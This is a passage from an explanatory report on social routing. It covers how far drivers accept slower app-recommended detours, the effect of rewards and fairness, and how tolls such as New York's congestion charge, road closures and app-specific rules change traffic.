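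The rest of the gap could easily be chance, since the 41% is nine people out of 22 and the 31% is about 36 trips out of 116. Still, people's answers beforehand did predict their choices. Those who had said they would take the detour took it 56% of the time, compared with 17% for the others.

After each trip, the app asked drivers for the main reason for their decision. Thirteen people gave reasons for refusing the detour, and only three said it was too long. Others saw no heavy traffic on their usual route, expected the detour to be busy, or doubted their choice would make a difference. Nobody said they didn't want to help, though people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that.

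The 31% may overstate the effect of the advice, because drivers took a different route 12% of the time even when the app recommended their usual one. On the other hand, 28 drivers can't noticeably reduce a city's congestion, so the participants never saw any benefit from their sacrifice.

### A wider gap in Helsinki

Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, ran a similar comparison in Helsinki and Amsterdam, but with detours meant to keep cars out of residential areas, avoid school zones or reduce emissions. They asked 66 drivers whether they would accept no extra time on a 20-minute trip, or up to 2, 5 or 8 minutes more. At least 95% accepted some extra time in every version of the question.

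Of these drivers, 36 then used an app from the navigation company TomTom that showed the fastest route and the slower one, with the travel time for each. Drivers in Helsinki chose the slower route 47% of the time. The figure for Amsterdam was 62%, but it comes from eight people and 29 route requests, too few to conclude much about the city.

Part of the difference between 95% and 47% comes from how the survey asked the question. It counted anyone willing to lose up to 2 minutes as compliant, while the detours the app offered in Helsinki averaged 4.6 minutes. But even for detours that added no more than 10% to the fastest time (2 minutes on a 20-minute trip), compliance was only 57% for residential areas and 60% for school zones.

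Drivers can also change their minds after choosing a route. In *Drivers’ compliance with social route recommendations*, Vol, Vosough and Roncoli (2023) compared the route drivers picked before setting out with the one they drove. The chance of switching depended on how much time the driver would lose, the driver's background and certain driving habits. The number of drivers who select the slower route in an app would therefore be an inaccurate measure of the app's effect on traffic.

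All of these people volunteered, and Van Essen's survey reached its respondents partly through a university's staff website. In the Helsinki and Amsterdam sample, 75% were men and most had a university degree. Drivers who sign up for a study of considerate routing are probably more considerate than average, so I expect the general public to comply less.

### How much longer is too long?

Mariotte and colleagues, in *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum* (2021), used a survey to estimate how much extra travel time a given share of drivers would accept. They tested detours that added up to 50% to the shortest travel time. According to Vosough and Roncoli's review of the research, about 80% of respondents accepted a 10% detour. The share fell almost linearly as detours got longer, then dropped sharply beyond 30%. On a 28-minute commute, a 10% detour adds about 3 minutes and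 a 30% detour about 8.

What people say in surveys differs from what they do, so the shape of this curve is probably more reliable than its height. The review also describes a survey in which people's choices depended more on the difference in travel time between the two routes than on the travel time itself.

Szep and colleagues asked about joining a lasting scheme, not about taking a single detour. In 2021 they surveyed 786 Dutch car commuters from a representative panel, whose average trip to work took about 28 minutes. Each person decided whether to join each of 16 versions of the scheme. Half saw it presented as a sacrifice for others, while the other half read that it shortened the average trip for everyone who took part, including themselves.

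The table shows the share of people expected to join, calculated from the estimates in the researchers' simplest model. The first four rows assume that each person's participation saves 75 minutes of travel time across the network over ten days.

| Scheme | Presented as a sacrifice | Presented as a shared benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 extra minutes, 2 days in 10, 80% of other drivers taking part | 75% | 74% |
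| As above, but with 20% of other drivers taking part | 69% | 67% |
| As in the first row, but 4 days in 10 | 65% | 66% |
| As in the first row, but 7 extra minutes | 50% | 54% |
| 7 extra minutes, 4 days in 10, 20% taking part, 40 minutes saved | 31% | 36% |

People seem to prefer frequent short detours to occasional long ones. Four 3-minute detours add 12 minutes to a driver's travel time and two 7-minute detours add 14, but the longer detours put off far more people. Planners should therefore spread small detours across many drivers.

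The amount of time a detour saved other people had almost no effect, on average, on whether drivers in this survey would accept it. Reducing the saving from 75 minutes to 40 changes the predicted share who accept by less than one percentage point. This is a problem for planners, because the best detours are the ones that save other people the most time. Respondents may have found the figure hard to interpret, or they may have cared more about doing their part than about how much it helped. The simple model also does not account for large differences between people, and a model that did fitted the answers much better.

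A less formal poll had a similar result. TU Delft's *How do Royal Dutch Touring Club ANWB panellists feel about social routing* reports that six in ten of 500 panel members at a Dutch motoring club were willing to drive a slightly longer route. The poll proposed a short detour once a week. Some members liked the idea because it required so little of them, while others objected that the extra kilometres would be bad for the environment.

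### Rewards and the example of other drivers

In Vosough and Roncoli's survey, money had the largest effect. These are the answers for a detour around residential areas:

| What the message offered | Would accept at least 5 extra minutes | Would accept 8 extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Travel times and the benefit to residents | 48% | 6% |
| The same, and news that 50% of other drivers comply | 61% | 8% |
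| The same, and news that 90% of other drivers comply | 65% | 15% |
| Points worth €2 for city activities | 78% | 30% |
| €1 in cash | 83% | 33% |

Both rewards had statistically significant effects, as did hearing that 90% of others comply. One euro in cash worked about as well as points worth two euros.

A reward also goes to people who would have taken the detour without it. In this survey, 48% of drivers said they would accept a 5-minute detour unpaid, and 83% said they would accept it for €1. If drivers did what they said, a city would pay all 83% to gain only 35 percentage points, so each additional detour would cost about €2.40. That might still be worth paying if the detour saved other drivers 24 minutes, as in the earlier freeway example.

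Van Essen and colleagues doubted that rewards help much. They compared the 31% compliance in their study with the 21 to 28% in a Rotterdam laboratory study where drivers could earn points. But those two experiments differ in many other ways. Vosough and Roncoli's result is more convincing because they compared answers from the same people with and without a reward, although it shows only what people say they would do. Their app didn't offer rewards, so the study didn't test whether €1 changes real trips.

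Vosough and Roncoli warn that rewards make driving cheaper and may attract people who would otherwise take a bus or train. *Learning to Incentivise* (2026) simulated rewards for drivers in the Kamppi area of Helsinki, aiming to reduce travel time, emissions or both. Its method was reliable with an unlimited budget, but the simulation did not model whether drivers would follow the routes they were paid to take.

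### Care and fairness

Szep and colleagues argue that people could have two moral reasons to cooperate, care and fairness. Refusing to make a sacrifice for strangers may show a lack of care, but it isn't unfair to them. If a scheme benefits everybody, including you, and its burdens and benefits are fairly shared, then refusing to contribute is free riding, which is unfair. Fairness, as well as kindness, can therefore be a reason to join a scheme that makes its participants better off.

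Two weeks after the survey, the researchers gave the same people a standard questionnaire about moral values. When the scheme was presented as a sacrifice, people who scored very highly on care were more willing to join, by about as much as if each detour were 2 minutes shorter. When it was presented as a shared benefit, those who scored very highly on fairness were more willing to join, by a similar amount. People strongly loyal to their own group were less willing, perhaps because other drivers are strangers to them.

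The link with care is fairly clear, but the contrast between the two presentations is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect of fairness was also positive when the scheme was presented as a sacrifice, and the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error. How the scheme was presented also barely changed how many people joined overall.

The difference between relying on kindness and sharing the benefit may matter more over time. A scheme that depends on kindness puts most of the burden on the kindest drivers and gives most of the benefit to those who care only about their own trip. Szep and colleagues expect a shared-benefit scheme to last longer because participants have less reason to leave. They also point out that it is harder to run, since the operator has to make sure that participants gain.

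### Is partial compliance enough?

Even 31% compliance could help if the app advises more drivers to switch than it needs. Suppose it wants 500 of the 1,000 drivers on Pigou's roads to take the wide road. If it advises 500 and 31% comply, only 155 move, which achieves 52% of the possible saving. If it advises all 1,000, 310 move, which achieves 86%. It is optimistic to assume that compliance would stay at 31%, because the wide road would then take almost 19 minutes longer than the narrow one.

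In Van Essen's more realistic model of Twente, achieving half of the possible saving in travel time required about 30% of travellers to be willing to take a detour, which is close to the compliance she measured in the same region. But this would reduce travel time by only 1.8%.

Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, simulated an app that learns from past behaviour how each driver is likely to respond to advice. The app calculates the system optimum, then picks the set of recommendations expected to bring traffic closest to it. On a grid of 16 junctions, this worked better than advice that assumed everyone would comply. The app predicted about 86% of choices correctly, but the simulated drivers followed a fixed rule, and real drivers would be harder to predict.

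This approach also has a fairness problem, because an app that learns who usually says yes may keep asking the same people. Their compliance may then fall as they tire of it. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) partly accounts for this by letting simulated drivers' compliance change with traffic and with how well earlier advice turned out. Field trials lasting only weeks can't show how quickly real drivers lose patience.

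### Would a passenger mind less?

Autonomous vehicles could avoid the problem of compliance, since a passenger can't refuse a turn. A passenger who is reading or asleep may not care much about an extra 3 minutes, or even notice them.

The evidence on how people value time in a driverless car suggests the opposite, though it is old. University of Washington's *Americans would rather drive themselves than have an autonomous vehicle drive them* (2019) describes a survey on commuting in which people considered time in a ride-hailing car at least 13% less costly than time spent driving themselves. When the researchers said the car had no driver, people considered time in it 15% more costly than driving.

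By that measure, 10 extra minutes in a driverless car feel like 11.5 minutes at the wheel. The simulations of competing fleets in the previous section assumed an average of about 7 minutes. Few of the people surveyed in 2019 could have ridden in a driverless car, and people who now use robotaxis regularly may feel differently.

Very few researchers, if any, seem to have asked passengers directly whether they would accept a slower route to help other traffic. Simulations usually assume an answer. *Decentralized Optimization of Vehicle Route Planning* (2020), for example, gives each vehicle in an autonomous fleet an adjustable level of selfishness and leaves the question of how to encourage altruism to other research.

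Surveys about crashes offer a rough analogy. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) summarises a series in which people strongly supported cars that minimise the total harm in an accident, but were more willing to buy a car that protected its passengers when they imagined riding with a colleague or their family. People might be more willing to give up time than to risk their lives. But a crash is unlikely, while a commuter in an altruistic vehicle would lose time repeatedly.

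Passengers who dislike the detours can switch to another service, and the company may lose all of their future trips. When a human driver ignores advice, traffic loses the benefit of only one detour. An operator could measure the risk by offering randomly chosen riders a slower route at a discount and checking how many accept and how many book again. The discount would also be fairer, especially if the fare depends on distance or time, because otherwise passengers would pay extra for helping everyone else.

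### Taking turns

The obvious way to make detours fair is to have drivers take turns. This works well on Pigou's roads because the saving there is so large, but elsewhere it is often tiny. In the earlier example of a town with a main road and side streets, the system optimum puts 16% of through drivers on the slower route. If all through drivers took turns, each would use it about one day in six and save an average of 5 seconds a trip compared with the user equilibrium. Drivers would notice the slow days but not such a small average saving.

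Taking turns is also hard to organise among people who travel at different times or to different places. A visitor who takes the slower route on a single trip can't be given the faster one tomorrow in return. A 7-minute delay may also matter much more to a parent who is late for nursery than to someone driving home to watch television. An app could let people skip a turn when they say they are in a hurry, but it couldn't easily check whether that was true.

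Paying drivers avoids some of these difficulties, since they receive the money on the day of the detour. It also lets drivers who are short of time decline. Those who accept may mostly be people who need the money, and opinions will differ on whether that is a fair exchange.

### Telling drivers the truth

The experiments give little reason to think that drivers comply more when an app recommends the slower route without saying that it is slower. In Van Essen's survey, people complied less with the plain recommendation than with the messages that gave more information, and on real commutes the plain recommendation and the full explanation had no measurable difference in compliance. The drivers in Helsinki could see exactly how much time they would lose and still chose the slower route almost half the time.

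Drivers also seem to want to decide for themselves whether to divert. *Driver Expectations toward Strategic Routing* (Kröller, Hüffner and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-stage study with 457 participants. They were very interested in seeing suggested diversions, even ones they weren't inclined to take, but were unwilling to have their route changed automatically. The reason for the detour and the extra time both affected their willingness to divert. Rewards made diversions more effective but hardly made people like them more, and the researchers suspect that drivers mistrust a system that relies heavily on payment.

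*Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (Smith, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState, objected that drivers hadn't agreed to Google's experiment in ten US cities. The headline makes the detours sound longer than the experiment's design suggests, since Google chose alternatives with similar travel times. But the complaint about consent applies even to short detours. A notice in the app's settings, with a way to opt out, would address most of that complaint.

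Concealment could also make users trust an app less. *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (Brown, Nadendla and Das, 2025) models a driver who averages the app's predicted travel time with their own estimate, weighting the app's prediction by their trust in it. Suppose the app predicts 20 minutes for a route that the driver expects to take 30, and the driver thinks the other options would take 24. With a trust of 0.7, the average is 23 minutes and the driver accepts the route, but with a trust of 0.5 it is 25 and the driver refuses. In the model, an app can estimate trust over repeated trips and offer a second or third route if the driver turns down the first. Brown and colleagues tested the method only on simulated drivers.

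If real drivers behave at all like this, those who learn that an app has passed off slow routes as fast ones would be less likely to follow its advice on any later trip, even when the advice is good for them.

### Can one app afford to send its users the slow way?

As Kröller and colleagues point out, navigation companies compete for customers, so they can only offer detours that don't put drivers off. Most of the benefit of a detour goes to other people, many of whom use a rival app or none. Google Research reports that users and non-users shared the gains from its experiment, which is good for the city but gives drivers no reason to choose Google Maps. A company that routes for market share, as in some of the fleet models, would drop the detours as soon as it started losing customers over them.

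Very short detours are the exception, because a driver can't tell whether a 21-minute trip would have taken 20 minutes on another road, and arrival times vary by more than a minute from day to day. An app could therefore probably assign many detours of a minute or so without drivers noticing. In the freeway example, one such detour saved other drivers a total of 24 minutes. Longer detours would probably have to be optional.

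The app could show drivers both routes, with the delay each would cause to other people, and let them choose. A city that wanted more drivers to take the slower route could pay for a reward, since the app's company has little reason to. Drivers who rely on their own knowledge would never see the offer, and they made up 44% of the drivers in Vosough and Roncoli's sample.

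## What can tolls and rules do?

A toll can lead selfish drivers to take the routes that are best for traffic as a whole, because it makes them pay for the delay they cause other people. But it often leaves those drivers worse off unless they get the money back. New York has charged drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan since January 2025, and the best estimate is that this made traffic there 11% faster. Fewer vehicles now enter the area, so better routes can't account for all the gain. Closing a road or banning a turn can also help, but a rule that applies only to navigation apps may change very little.

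### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

Suppose a city puts a toll on every road equal to the congestion externality there, f × t′(f), calculated for traffic at the system optimum. Drivers then pay for the delay they cause others, so they compare routes by that delay plus their own travel time. As explained earlier, when selfish drivers compare routes this way, the user equilibrium is the system optimum. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (Li, Skopalik and Uetz, 2026) calls this marginal-cost toll the "canonical remedy" for selfish routing.

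On Pigou's roads, the toll on the narrow road equals the value of half an hour of a driver's time, which is $10 if all 1,000 drivers value an hour at $20. With 500 drivers on each road, a trip takes 30 minutes on the narrow road, plus the $10 toll, and 60 minutes on the wide one, so drivers find the two equally good. The wide road has no toll because a driver there delays nobody.

The city has to calculate the toll for the traffic it wants, which may differ greatly from the traffic it has. Before the toll, everyone uses the narrow road, and each driver causes an hour of delay. A fixed toll of $20, set to match that delay, would empty the narrow road, and every trip would take an hour on the wide one.

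### Where the gain goes

The $10 toll saves 250 hours of driving each morning, worth $5,000, and collects $5,000 from the 500 drivers who pay it, so only the city is better off than before. If the city gave every driver $5, whichever road they took, each would gain the equivalent of 15 minutes.

Tolls can easily leave drivers worse off if every route slows down with traffic. In the earlier example of a town with a main road and side streets, 3,000 through drivers each take 23 minutes at the user equilibrium. The marginal-cost tolls are $4.20 on the main road and about $3.50 on the side streets. With the toll converted to time, each trip is then equivalent to 35.2 minutes. Each hour, the city collects over $12,000, while drivers together save less than 3 hours of travel time, worth about $50.

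Much smaller tolls would produce the same routes, because drivers compare one road with another. In this example, a toll of 67 cents on the main road and none on the side streets is enough. The larger tolls are also meant to make people consider whether a trip is worth the delay it causes. If the number of trips is fixed, the larger tolls mostly transfer money from drivers to the toll collector.

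Braess's network shows how much the choice of toll can matter to drivers. With 4,000 cars and no toll, everyone takes the shortcut and spends 80 minutes driving, while at the system optimum only 500 cars take the shortcut.

| Toll | Average trip (minutes) | Trip plus toll, in minutes' worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| Marginal-cost toll on each congested road | 64.7 | 90 |
| Toll on the shortcut only, worth 22.5 minutes | 64.7 | 67.5 |

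Both sets of tolls lead drivers to take the best routes, but the first leaves every driver worse off unless the city returns the money to them. With the second, all drivers are better off even if the city wastes the money.

### When some people's time is worth more to them

Some people value an hour at more than $20, and others at less. Suppose half the drivers on Pigou's roads value it at $40 and the other half at $10. With the $10 toll, the first group takes the narrow road, because saving half an hour is worth $20 to them. It is worth only $5 to the second group, who take the wide road. Any toll between $5 and $20 gives the same result.

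The toll gives the fast road to the people who would pay most for it, which a planner counting minutes would not do. Each person in the first group gains $10, and the second group's trips still take an hour. If the wide road slowed down with traffic, the second group would lose. People may value an hour at $10 because they have little money, not because they have time to spare, so the toll sorts drivers partly by income.

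Setting the tolls is harder too, because the same charge affects people differently. Li and colleagues cite work by Richard Cole, Yevgeniy Dodis and Tim Roughgarden showing that tolls set separately for each road can still lead to the optimum under suitable conditions. They add that such tolls can be complex, high and unpopular.

### Paying to go first

Li and colleagues analyse a voluntary alternative, in which drivers on each road can pay a fee for priority. Paying drivers go ahead of everyone else, so only other paying drivers can delay them. A road's travel time is the average across all drivers in this order, so on Pigou's narrow road, where 500 cars average 30 minutes, the driver at the back takes an hour.

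They proved that if each road's fee equals its marginal-cost toll, and travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, the equilibrium is the system optimum. But the scheme may be less voluntary than it sounds. On Pigou's roads, the fee is worth 30 minutes, and all 500 drivers on the narrow road pay it. Anyone who refused would go last and take an hour, so refusing would save nothing. Drivers pay the same as they would under a compulsory toll, and because they all have priority, none of them gets ahead.

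Priority fees also can't reproduce the effect of the cheap toll on Braess's shortcut, because the shortcut is never congested and nobody would pay for priority there. The city would have to sell priority on the congested roads, which would leave drivers bearing the equivalent of 90 minutes.

The fees have to differ between roads. Li and colleagues constructed a network with one uncongested route and many congested ones. The congested routes have one road, two roads, four roads and so on. The right fee for a whole route is the same for each of them, so the fee per road should halve each time the number of roads doubles. A single fee for every road would be far too low on the routes with few roads, and so high on the routes with many roads that nobody would use them. As the number of routes grows, the price of anarchy under a single fee approaches 4/3, the same as with no fees.

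On real roads, it is hard to let paying drivers overtake everyone else. The nearest equivalent is a toll lane on a highway, and some studies suggest that these lanes can worsen congestion in the free lanes.

### New York's congestion charge

New York's toll is much simpler than the ones in the theory. Car drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays or 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends, and a quarter of that at other times. Two highways along the edges of the island are exempt. The charge doesn't depend on how far a car drives inside the zone. Entering at 6 a.m. on a weekday costs the same as entering in the late afternoon, when traffic is far slower.

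In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) used Google Maps data to estimate that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. They combined data from other US cities to match New York's traffic before the toll, then compared the two afterwards. The comparison matters because traffic in other cities also sped up in early 2025. The first version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), estimated 15% from the first two months, a figure that news reports still repeat.

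Other measures give a less clear picture. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which collects the toll and runs the subway, compared 2025 with 2024. MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) gives these changes for periods ending in September or October:

| Measure | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the zone | −11% |
| Miles driven in the zone | −7.1% |
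| Speeds in the zone and on the exempt highways | +4.6% |
| Speeds on bridges and tunnels into the zone, weekday mornings | +23% |

The increase in speed measured by the MTA is smaller than 11% partly because it covers different roads, and perhaps because traffic would have slowed without the toll. Simply comparing two years can't separate the toll's effect from the effects of roadworks, deliveries and other changes.

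The toll still seems to reduce the number of cars. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of public records, found 3.4% fewer weekday entries between March and mid-September 2026 than in the same part of 2025. But yellow taxi speeds, as measured by the city, fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records. SparkyData also notes that the number of vehicles entering this part of Manhattan has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, but taxis still got slower during the 2010s. Speed depends on how many vehicles enter, how long they stay and how much road they have. I trust the 11% most as an estimate of the toll's effect, because it is the only one of these figures that accounts for what would have happened without the toll.

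### Faster roads outside the zone

A driver who gives up a trip to Manhattan also leaves more room on the roads leading there. Cook and colleagues found that speeds also rose outside the zone. In the first version of their paper, speeds rose by 16% on roads where at least 80% of the traffic had been heading into the zone, and by 4% on roads where less than 20% had been.

Drivers avoiding the toll could have crowded onto other roads. The first version found that traffic in the Bronx was 2.5% slower, but a later analysis with data up to June 2025 found that speeds had risen there too. The MTA also estimates that driving on the exempt highways fell by about 4%, so there is little sign that drivers moved onto them in large numbers. Results elsewhere have varied. According to studies that Cook and colleagues cite, London's charge reduced traffic on free roads leading to the centre, while Milan's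 increased it on some roads that drivers could use instead.

The same drop in traffic can raise speeds much more on one road than on another. At 3 p.m., the number of cars per mile fell by about as much in the Holland Tunnel as on the Queensboro Bridge, but speeds rose by 25% in the tunnel and by over 50% on the bridge, because each additional car had been adding more to travel time on the bridge.

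### Who gained and who paid

In the slides for *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook and colleagues calculate the daily gains and losses for people in private cars, valuing everyone's time at $40 an hour. The time saved per trip, shown below, is derived from their totals.

| | Trips that pay the toll | Other car trips |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
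| Hours saved per day | 12,780 | 89,930 |
| Time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Average toll | $7.90 | None |
| Gain or loss per day, before counting the revenue | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

As in the theory, drivers who pay are worse off on average until they get the money back. A driver would have to value an hour at $169 for the time saved to be worth the toll. This calculation leaves out people who stopped driving in, some of whom gave up trips they wanted to make. The toll revenue, $468 million after expenses by the end of October 2025, goes to public transport, so drivers get it back only if they also take the bus or train.

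Most of the benefit to drivers comes from savings of a few seconds on trips that never go near the zone. Those seconds add up to a large sum only if a 12-second saving is worth 13 cents to a driver who almost certainly doesn't notice it. Such small savings are also hard to measure. The first version of the paper estimated the gain on trips outside the zone at about 1%, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

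Taxi passengers do much better than people in their own cars, paying about $1 a trip and saving about 2 minutes. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) see this as a major flaw, because private cars are a minority of traffic in the zone and most other vehicles have little reason to stay away. The entry counts fit this criticism. From 2025 to 2026, weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2%.

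### Fewer trips, new times and new routes

The 11% gain in speed isn't comparable to the 4 to 8% that selfish routing adds to travel time in models of whole cities. Those models keep the number of trips fixed and change only the routes, while New York's toll reduced the number of trips. Some of the people who stopped driving probably took the subway instead, although its ridership was already growing.

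The toll seems to have had less effect on when people travel. In *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, Pandit (2025) found a 5.75% shift in the timing of activity around 5 a.m. on weekdays, when the price rises from $2.25 to $9, and no shift around the other price changes. Moving trips at 5 a.m. does little for congestion, because the roads are fairly clear then. New York charges the same price all day, whereas a toll that peaked in the late afternoon would give people a reason to avoid the worst hours.

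Tolls like this are also politically risky. Before New York's began, 29% of residents supported it. In Stockholm, support rose from 36% before a similar charge to 66% a year after it started. The Trump administration tried to withdraw federal approval for New York's toll, but a judge ruled the attempt unlawful in spring 2026. *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026) reported on November 11 that the administration was still pursuing an appeal. A week later, the administration offered $100 million in grants that other large cities can use for traffic measures, including congestion charges (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*).

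### Closing a road or banning a turn

A city can also forbid a route instead of charging for it. In Braess's network with 4,000 cars, closing the shortcut cuts every trip from 80 minutes to 65. The toll on the shortcut lowers the average to 64.7 minutes, but counting the toll as time, each driver's trip is equivalent to 67.5 minutes. So if the city keeps the money, drivers are better off with the closure.

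The closure does harm when there is less traffic. When 2,000 cars are on the road, trips take 40 minutes with the shortcut and 55 without it. Under the toll, all 2,000 drivers would still use the shortcut, because paying would be better than taking an old route. A rush-hour ban on turning into the shortcut would also avoid the problem, provided the city knew which hours to choose.

Local authorities can keep through traffic off residential streets completely or only limit it. A barrier halfway along the side streets in the earlier example would leave every house accessible but send all 3,000 through drivers down the main road. Their trips would take 25 minutes instead of 23, adding 100 hours in total. Unlike speed bumps, a barrier delays residents only when they have to go round it to reach the other side.

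A toll could reduce through traffic without stopping it entirely. If the nuisance from each car is as bad as 12 minutes of driving, the best number of through cars is 240 an hour. A toll worth 4 minutes, or $1.33, would reduce the traffic from 400 cars an hour to 240. Unlike a barrier, it would also let someone in a hurry pay to get through. But the city would need cameras and a way to exempt residents, and it would have to decide how bad the nuisance is.

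Wider bans on driving are even cruder, because they stop trips regardless of how much those trips matter to the people making them. They also raise no money. Still, Cook and colleagues cite evidence from Santiago, Mexico City, Paris and elsewhere that limiting who may drive, or banning cars from some areas, can ease congestion and pollution in the city centre.

### Rules that bind only apps or fleets

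Unlike a barrier, a rule about which streets an app may recommend affects only drivers who follow the app. Suppose such a rule keeps apps from sending through traffic down the side streets, and 60% of the 3,000 drivers follow their apps. The side streets become quicker than the main road, so 400 of the other 1,200 drivers take them, and residents see as many cars as before. The rule would reduce side-street traffic only if more than 2,600 drivers, or 87%, followed their apps. In the Helsinki and Amsterdam study described earlier, 44% of drivers relied on their own knowledge.

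That calculation assumes that drivers without an app know about the side streets and notice when they are clear. If only 100 of them do, the rule reduces through traffic from 400 cars to 100. The rule would therefore work better where the shortcut is hard to find without an app than where local commuters have used it for years. Leonia's street closure avoided this weakness because it changed the apps' maps and also made all through drivers liable to a fine.

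The same reasoning applies to rules that keep a robotaxi fleet off certain streets. If a street is a useful shortcut, other drivers will take the robotaxis' place. But other through drivers have no reason to use a dead end like Battleview Drive in Atlanta, so keeping the fleet out would remove nearly all of the extra traffic there.
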